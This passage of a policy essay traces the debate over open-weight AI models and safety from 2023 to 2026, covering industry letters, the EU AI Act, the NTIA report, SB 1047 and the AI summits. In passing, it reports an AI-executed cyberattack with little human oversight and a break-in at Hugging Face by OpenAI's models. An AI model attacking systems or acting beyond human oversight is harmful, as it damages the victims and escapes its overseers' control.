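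LeCun's new job gives him a different interest. He raised $1 billion for his company, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta’s ex AI boss is convinced his former employer is betting on*. He told his UN audience that the company depended on the hypothesis that AI needs another revolution because language models deal badly with the physical world. He therefore benefits if investors believe that language models have severe limits, a belief that also makes those models sound less dangerous. But he told the US Senate much the same in September 2023, long before he had a company to finance.

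Meta's behaviour changed more than LeCun's opinions did. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In June 2026 French Tech Journal described Meta as having "clammed up" and left the most advanced open models to Chinese laboratories. Meta still signed the companies' letter in support of open weights that July. The signature was weak evidence that Meta would publish its own models, since a company can defend the right to publish models while publishing fewer itself.

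### How LeCun's account of motives shifted

LeCun repeated his 2023 accusation in November 2025, as he was preparing to leave Meta. Anthropic had reported a cyberattack that it said an AI system had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

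In the autumn of 2026, LeCun said more about ideology than money. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026) reported that on 16 September, at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, he said Amodei had called for slower development of advanced models partly to make himself look ethical. LeCun also stressed that Open Philanthropy had helped to finance Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-making organisation linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many people in the movement worry that AI could cause human extinction.

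LeCun was blunter in an interview with Fortune two weeks later. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He said he meant effective altruism, which he called "super toxic", and that he thought Amodei was "completely deluded" about the risks. Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold diverse views.

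This accusation differs from the one of 2023, because a deluded man believes what he is saying and is not inventing a danger to win favourable rules. LeCun also told Forlini that warnings of human extinction were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which fits badly with the idea that companies spread fear for profit. Both claims can be true only if the fear hurts sales but brings regulation that more than makes up for the loss. His complaint about arrogance has stayed constant, and he spoke of a "superiority complex" in 2023, at VivaTech and again at Sciences Po.

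### Investors and researchers appeal to Washington

Andreessen Horowitz organised a letter to President Biden in early November 2023, less than a week after the Joint Statement. Most of the signatories were investors and company founders, and LeCun also signed. The signatories objected to Biden's new executive order on AI, especially its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". They feared the definition would apply to open-source developers and small companies, which could not meet requirements designed for the largest firms.

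The definition covered models with at least "tens of billions of parameters", a size several open models had already reached. But for the time being, the order's main reporting duty applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. By a standard estimate, the largest Llama 2 model had used less than a hundredth of that. The signatories' objection to the loose definition was reasonable, but the order placed no immediate reporting burden on the open developers of the time. Mark Surman and Camille François, who organised the Joint Statement, welcomed the order that week.

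In announcing the letter, Andreessen Horowitz claimed that open source was "the only way to keep software safe and free from monopoly". The Joint Statement's signatories had just rejected the idea that proprietary control was the only path to safety. The investors made the same kind of claim about openness, and it is stronger than anything in the Joint Statement except its last line.

Researchers took the lead again in August 2025, when Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI started the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. He was responding to the success of Chinese open models such as Alibaba's Qwen and those from DeepSeek. He argued that researchers and companies build on the best open models they can find, so the United States would lose influence over AI if those models were Chinese. He called for American laboratories with at least 10,000 leading processors to train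 open models.

LAION had asked for something similar in 2023, a public centre with ten times as many processors. It wanted several countries to share the centre, and presented it as an alternative to a pause. The ATOM Project instead sought an advantage for the United States, which gave American companies and officials a reason to support open models even if they had never considered whether openness makes AI safer.

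### The companies' letter of July 2026

The Chinese model Kimi K3 prompted the largest of the company letters. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026, and it came close to the leading American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese open models. Twenty-five organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July to argue against such restrictions.

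Three of the 25 were investment firms: Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital and Y Combinator. Most of the others sold chips, software, computing services or models. Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Mozilla were among the 25, and people from all four had signed the Joint Statement. None of the 25 was a university. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including the research group EleutherAI and Interconnects AI, Lambert's newsletter.

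The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted the self-interest of Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, all of which gain if open AI spreads. It also noted that the leading closed developers, which were absent at launch, would gain if Washington blocked Moonshot.

The signatories discussed access, competition and customers' control before turning to safety in the sixth of ten paragraphs. Their argument about safety was more careful than the Joint Statement's.

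| Subject | Joint Statement, 2023 | Companies' letter, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Individuals | Companies and other organisations |
| Main claim about safety | Public access and scrutiny make technology safer | Openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety |
| Closed models | Proprietary control is not the only path to protection | Closed models can fail unseen, and relying on a few creates single points of failure |
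| Withdrawing a released model | Not mentioned | Original developers lose control, and changes are hard to trace or reverse |
| Harms to prepare for | "Current and future harms" | "Real and demonstrated harms" |
| Kind of openness | From open source to open science | Mainly open weights |

The companies answered concerns about losing control over released weights by arguing that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face had just faced this need during the break-in by OpenAI's models.

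For anyone worried about severe risks, the companies' position is weaker in one respect. The Joint Statement's signatories wanted to reduce future harms as well as present ones, whereas the companies praised open models for allowing protections tied to harms already demonstrated. That approach suits fraud or ordinary hacking, which society can survive and learn from, but it is a poor guide to an engineered pandemic, which might kill millions of people the first time it happens.

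Most of what the companies added had little to do with safety. They wrote that "America wins the AI era" by spreading AI through factories, hospitals, farms and schools, and that the United States should lead in building open AI. The Joint Statement's signatories, who came from several countries and included a French minister, had not appealed to national interest in this way. The companies also told customers that open weights would let them keep control of their data, avoid dependence on one supplier and own the value they created.

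Their defence of distillation was a response to an accusation made two days earlier. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 by training Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies that did this covertly on an industrial scale. LeMagIT cited experts who found the claim hard to believe, because Anthropic had announced Fable 5 only five weeks before Kimi K3 came out and had suspended access for part of that time. Many signatories had an interest in keeping distillation legal. SpaceX, which signed later, owns xAI, and Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI distilled OpenAI's models.

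The companies repeated some of the researchers' earlier requests, asking policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. But they did not ask developers to publish training data, which auditors such as Birhane had needed to find harmful material.

### Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. After the letter appeared, he and others accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous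 capabilities "a public good".

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argued that it did not matter whether such a model had open weights, because the most dangerous one might be a secret model that only the Chinese army and security services could use.

He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and that the models might not act as intended. He thought open weights could make these dangers worse, because developers lose control of a model once they release it. But he saw no use in banning American businesses from running Chinese models, since the attackers were unlikely to be "legitimate US businesses". He conceded that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had "never been my goal".

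He proposed three other measures:

- stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling
- deter industrial-scale distillation
- require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, while exempting less capable ones such as those from start-ups and universities

Amodei agreed with the companies that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He did not accept that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily favours defenders. The signatories did not use that word, but they stated without qualification that open models "broaden defensive capability" and allow a broad community to develop safeguards. His example is a good objection to their argument about defenders. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus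 into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccinating a population takes years even in the best case. He wanted developers and governments to settle such questions by testing each model before release.

His proposals fit Anthropic's interests as closely as the letter fitted Nvidia's. Limits on chip sales would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and deprive Nvidia of customers, and action against distillation would protect Anthropic's product. The law firm Mishcon de Reya questioned why a sector accused of training on pirated books should object when others take its models' answers. It also argued that Anthropic, which sells models to US government and defence users, objects to the wrong state having capable AI, not to states having it in general. The firm wrote that this might be sound American policy, "but it is not a safety argument".

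The month before, the government order that LeCun condemned had allowed only Americans to use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not practically enforce that rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. It protested that other companies' models already offered the same capability. The Next Web compared this argument with the companies' letter and observed that in both cases a restriction would take the capability away only from people who follow the rules. Amodei said something similar about a ban on Chinese models, so his July position was at least consistent with what Anthropic had argued when its own sales were at stake.

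Whether open models could pass Amodei's tests depends on what counts as passing. If testers assume that attackers will remove a model's safeguards, and fail any model that would then be dangerous, the most capable open models might never pass. LeCun could then argue that the tests amounted to a ban, even though Amodei had not asked for one. But Amodei also pointed to recent research on training models in separable modules as one way to make open weights safer, and wrote that whether open models are riskier should be established by tests, not decided in advance.

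### Whether "open against safe" still describes the camps

According to Axios, OpenAI and Google signed the companies' letter the weekend after its release, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American laboratory that had not signed. Altman had already written that he was "glad to see" the support for open weights.

OpenAI's signature is hard to reconcile with what Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had written a week earlier. Ball called released models ungovernable. According to LeMagIT, he argued that the government could get regulated companies to avoid Chinese open models without a ban, by having every agency issue vague guidance that created legal uncertainty. Sacks called this underhand and said it would corrode the rule of law. Ball may have been speaking only for himself. OpenAI also had an interest both in keeping open models available and in discouraging their use, since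 it had published one in 2025 but earned its money from closed models.

Days after signing, OpenAI also endorsed the aim of "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter about preparing tools to slow automated AI research. The two positions are compatible, because a government could leave today's open models alone while preparing to slow the automated development of much more powerful ones. Willison listed Amodei among the employees' letter's signatories, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI unit signed it too, so people from three companies with different positions on open weights agreed about pacing. Both letters were easy for OpenAI to support because neither required it to publish or delay a model.

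"Open against safe" describes the companies badly. In July 2026 they disagreed most clearly about Chinese competitors, chip sales and distillation, and a closed developer could take either side on these. Amodei called for tests of both open and closed models. The phrase fits the scientists a little better, because LeCun and Hinton still disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify limits on who can have it.

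## What the statements changed in law, policy and press coverage

By July 2026, when the companies appealed to Washington, officials in Europe and the United States had been making decisions about open models for three years. Supporters of openness had written to many of these officials beforehand, and some decisions were partly favourable to them. But officials also hear from companies, foreign governments and their own advisers, so a favourable decision does not prove that a letter caused it.

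Four things would help to show that a letter influenced a decision. The letter has to come before the decision, and ideally before the first draft that contains it. The decision should match the letter in a specific way, such as an unusual phrase or a particular exemption, because many people call for "innovation" independently. Officials may cite the letter. No simpler explanation should fit the facts equally well. Influence is hardest to show when a letter stops officials from adopting a rule, because it may leave no trace in the final text.

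### The AI Act's exemptions for open models

LAION sent its first letter to the European Parliament on 28 April 2023. Thirteen days later the two lead committees agreed their text of the AI Act, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). Pingen's *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* (2023) reports that the full Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June. Parliament exempted open-source components but not foundation models, so at this stage the letter had failed on LAION's most important point.

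Parliament then reached a deal with the member governments in December 2023. The final Act has two exemptions for open-source AI. One covers AI systems, meaning products built on models. The Act does not apply to systems with free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50, according to the clause as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The exemption for systems has little effect because the Act places almost no duties on any other systems.

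The other exemption covers general-purpose models, the Act's term for what Parliament had called foundation models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as of July 2026, the developer of such a model has four main duties:

- keep technical documentation ready for the authorities
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their products
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
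- publish a summary of the content used for training

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two obligations if their licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and they publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

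| LAION's request in April 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Exempt open models, where appropriate, from duties designed for closed services | Exempt from two of the four duties, unless the model poses systemic risk |
| Make duties proportionate to risk | Two tiers of duties, with the heavier one for models with systemic risk |
| Reconsider the category of "general purpose AI" | Lawmakers kept the category and gave it a chapter of the Act |
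| Build public supercomputers for open research | Not in the Act; the EU supports "AI factories" separately |

EU policy matches the statements' requests only in part, and only in general terms. In November 2025, LAION and others were still asking for reserved capacity in the AI factories for open-source work, in a letter published by the Open Source Initiative. The final AI Act is closer to a July 2023 paper in which six organisations, including LAION, proposed two tiers of duties divided by a threshold. They also asked lawmakers to confirm that uploading a component to a public repository does not count as putting it on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, now states that doing so is not in itself a form of monetisation.

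Lawmakers did not accept the safety argument as a reason for a full exemption from the EU AI Act. Mishcon de Reya reproduces a recital under which transparency and an open-source licence are not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" for models with systemic risk. According to the same recital, open developers must still summarise their training data because an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about it. Auditors of open-weight models had raised a similar objection. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's favourable words about open source concern research, innovation and economic growth.

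The exemption is so narrow that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the best-known open-weight model of 2024, would miss it on two grounds. Meta reported that training the model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. The model's licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which a free and open-source licence would not do.

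Developers of open models above the threshold must notify the European Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. They must also track and report serious incidents. LAION had warned about duties like this one.

Lobbying by national governments is the main rival explanation for the lighter treatment. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany wanted to protect Aleph Alpha, a model developer in Heidelberg. Unlike LAION, these governments had votes in the negotiation. Their pressure explains why the rules for all general-purpose models ended up fairly light, but it explains less well why open models got extra relief. Aleph Alpha sold access to closed models, and Mistral would soon withhold the weights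 of its best one, so both would have gained more from lighter rules for all models than from extra relief for open ones.

The special treatment of open source more likely came from the broader campaign by open-source organisations, which included LAION's letters. GitHub and Hugging Face had policy staff who followed the negotiations, and EU lawmakers were already working on similar exemptions for ordinary open-source software. LAION may have helped, but no official appears to have credited its letters.

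The Joint Statement came out during the final negotiations, five weeks before the deal. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, signed it, but his signature is better evidence that France already favoured open models than that the statement persuaded anyone in the French government.

### From the executive order to the Commerce Department's report

President Biden's executive order, issued the day before the Joint Statement, required the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and to report back to the president. The statement therefore cannot have caused the consultation, though its organisers could still try to influence the result.

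The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on communications policy, opened a consultation on 26 February 2024 with the notice *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The public had until 27 March to reply. Two days before the deadline, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology sent the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, a letter titled *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The Open Source Initiative hosts the letter, which 23 organisations and 24 academics signed.

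Camille François, who helped organise the Joint Statement, was one of the academics. Arvind Narayanan, Joelle Pineau and Bruce Schneier also signed both texts, although Schneier had resolved to stop signing group statements. Dawn Song signed this letter after signing the CAIS statement. The letter's paragraph on safety repeats almost word for word the Joint Statement's phrase about understanding AI's capabilities, risks and harms through "independent research, collaboration, and knowledge sharing".

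The letter is otherwise much more specific. The signatories asked the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, an idea they took from the paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. For instance, a claim that open models help people spread disinformation should come with a comparison to closed image generators and Photoshop. They wanted better ways of identifying risky models than the amount of computing power used in training. They went further than the Joint Statement in conceding that openness "may exacerbate risks from AI" in some situations. But they preferred enforcing laws against particular harms to restricting model weights.

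The signatories were especially worried about export controls, because the Commerce Department was also considering limits on sending AI models abroad. They argued that such controls might be unconstitutional. American courts had treated encryption source code as protected speech when the government tried to block its publication, and judges might see model weights the same way. The signatories also asked that the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science join the national security agencies in making the decision.

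The NTIA published its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024, after receiving 332 comments. It concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks crossed them, for example by limiting access to models.

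The report is organised around marginal risk, as the signatories had asked. But the NTIA made the test stricter in one respect, counting a risk as marginal only if open models added to the danger from closed models, other technologies and, where officials were considering restrictions, open models already released. It also warned, as the letter did not, that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another one.

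The NTIA acknowledged a weakness in its approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that a model is too dangerous to release may come only after its release. The agency therefore wanted the government to test the most capable closed models as an early warning of what open models would soon be able to do. It called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway", which commenters estimated at six to 18 months. By July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for hacking skills, which leaves officials less time than most commenters had expected.

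The report cites the March letter, which is direct evidence that officials had read it. The citation is in a note to the statement that commenters generally supported the marginal-risk approach. The same note quotes 17 comments in favour, including ones from Meta, Microsoft and the US Chamber of Commerce. The officials also cited Kapoor and colleagues directly. The letter probably helped to show that civil rights groups and academics supported a method that companies also wanted, but it was not the source of the idea.

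Another possible explanation is that Alan Davidson, who led the NTIA and ran the consultation, had worked for both organisations behind the letter, first the Center for Democracy and Technology and later Mozilla, where he was a vice-president. He may have listened to them more carefully for that reason, or he may already have agreed with them.

Even so, this is the clearest link between the Joint Statement and a government decision. Some of the same people wrote a more detailed text for one official, and her department cited it and reached a similar conclusion. The March signatories had not asked for monitoring or restrictions, so the officials' interest in monitoring and possible restrictions came from elsewhere.

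### Federal policy since 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-source and open-weight models. In June 2026, after concern grew about what advanced models could do to computer security, he signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials showed leading companies how the review would work. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the review is voluntary and exempts open models.

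According to Xinhua, China's state news agency, which relied on American press reports, the review covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Open-weight models might have to undergo it later if their capabilities advanced suddenly. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders cannot check how it defines either condition.

In practice this resembles part of what the NTIA had recommended, because tests of closed models would give officials some months' notice of what open models might soon do. The NTIA also recommended acting on the results, but that part does not appear in the published accounts.

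The companies' letter of 24 July came before the exemption and could have influenced it. But its signatories were mainly arguing against restrictions on Chinese open models, which is a different question. The exemption also covers only American models, which suggests the administration did not accept the argument that open models are safer because anyone can inspect them, since that argument applies to Chinese models too.

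Competition with China explains the policy better. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the conservative Manhattan Institute, starts from the claim that Chinese laboratories are now the world's default source of open-weight models. It suggests letting American laboratories cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they regularly publish capable open models that have passed independent risk evaluations. Its reason for supporting open models is to win customers from China, and safety is a condition those models must meet.

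The administration's support has limits. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) reported on 20 August that a White House strategy named 15 technologies critical to national security and left out open-weight AI. The White House science office was still due to produce a separate plan for AI. Politicians are also still debating open models. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, names Hillary Clinton among those who see open models as riskier than equally powerful closed ones, and attributes the new scrutiny to fears about cyberattacks and the popularity of Chinese models.

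### The rival letters on California's SB 1047

Academics publicly took opposing sides on California's SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if they neglected their duties and the model caused a catastrophe.

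Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of the bill in August 2024 and called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Faculty members and students from the University of California and other universities signed a letter against it. They feared that developers would stop publishing the open models that academic research depends on. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image dataset helped start the deep learning boom, made a similar argument in Fortune that month.

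The supporters of openness had their clearest success before the final vote. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, narrowed the shutdown duty so that it applied only to copies under the developer's own control, and limited the original developer's responsibility for models that others had substantially retrained. When he announced further amendments in August, he said he had made these earlier changes "to accommodate the unique needs of the open source community". His explanation is good evidence of the community's influence, but he did not credit any particular letter, and some members of the community had lobbied him directly.

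The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His veto message does not mention open source. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. This is an argument for a different kind of regulation, and a law that applied it strictly would cover more open models than SB 1047 would have, because most open models are small.

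The academic critics had also complained about the bill's focus on models instead of uses, so the veto partly matches their view. On the same day, Newsom announced that Li would help the state develop new safeguards, which suggests he respected her judgement. But he had also heard from OpenAI, Meta, Google and investors, who all opposed the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California had asked him to veto it if it passed. A governor worried about the state's technology industry could have reached the same decision without a letter from professors. The academics may have given him evidence that scientists were divided, which made it easier to reject the advice of Hinton and Bengio.

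### What the Bletchley and Paris texts say about openness

The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the November 2023 summit, does not mention open-source AI or model weights. The governments asked the private developers of the most advanced systems to be more transparent about their plans and tests, but did not ask them to release their models. Only the UK government's supporting documents discuss open models.

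Before the Joint Statement appeared, officials had already put open-source models on the agenda of one session. The ministers and experts in that session may have read about the statement in the press, but nothing in the record of their discussion points to it. The participants who defended open models could have made the same points without it, since several worked with such models.

Mitchell Baker, Mozilla's chairwoman, wrote that the Paris summit of February 2025 was "a major shift" from Bletchley, because participants increasingly saw openness as essential to safety. Baker was on the summit's steering committee, so she knew the event better than most observers but also had more reason to call it a success.

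The summit's declaration supports her only in part. About 60 countries signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The signatories' priorities included "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". "Open" is the first adjective in that list, and the Bletchley declaration has no equivalent. The signatories also welcomed a new initiative on public-interest AI that covers openness. But they did not define "open", mention model weights or claim that openness makes AI safer. They also praised the Bletchley summit's work on safety.

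The speeches and funding support Mozilla's case more strongly. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, spoke of collaborative, open-source solutions as part of a European approach, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for open-source systems that would increase trust and reduce bias. Governments and foundations launched Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million. A new non-profit, ROOST, set out to provide the kind of free safety tools that participants in the Columbia Convening had found lacking.

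The change of host explains much of the difference between the summits. France, unlike Britain, had a leading open-model company to promote, and President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure. Mozilla and its allies had a role in organising the Paris summit, so they could influence it from inside and had less need for a public statement.

### Press coverage and public opinion

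The risk letters drew more attention from political leaders than the Joint Statement did. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act answered the pause letter with their own letter. They found some of the pause letter's claims alarmist but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked Biden and von der Leyen to call a world summit. Von der Leyen quoted the CAIS sentence in her annual address to Parliament that September, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in a speech the week before the Bletchley summit.

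Sunak had announced his summit on 7 June 2023, eight days after the CAIS statement. He had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May and wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, so the same caution applies to the risk letters as to the replies. But two leaders repeated the CAIS sentence word for word, and no head of government appears to have quoted the Joint Statement.

Nobody appears to have published a count of press coverage that includes the Joint Statement, which rules out a numerical comparison of its reach with that of the pause letter or the CAIS statement. The evidence is better on whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, as Lazar, Howard and Narayanan had complained. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate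 harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, some read headlines about present problems such as bias or misinformation, and others read headlines about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked them how worried they were about different dangers. If the critics were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have worried less about present harms.

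Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms. Across all the groups, participants worried more about present harms than about existential ones, much as AI researchers had.

The experiments count against the claim that warnings of extinction distract the public, at least in the short term. People can worry about two things at once, but parliaments have limited time for debate and newspapers have limited front-page space, and the experiments did not test whether the warnings displace other issues there. Participants also saw only a few headlines, far less than they would see in months of news coverage.

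Hoes and Gilardi also did not test the complaint that mattered most to the Joint Statement's organisers, that fear of extinction would lead governments to adopt licences no open developer could obtain. To test this claim about what voters and officials will support, researchers would have to give participants a warning to read, show some of them a reply defending openness as well, and then ask them all about particular policies.
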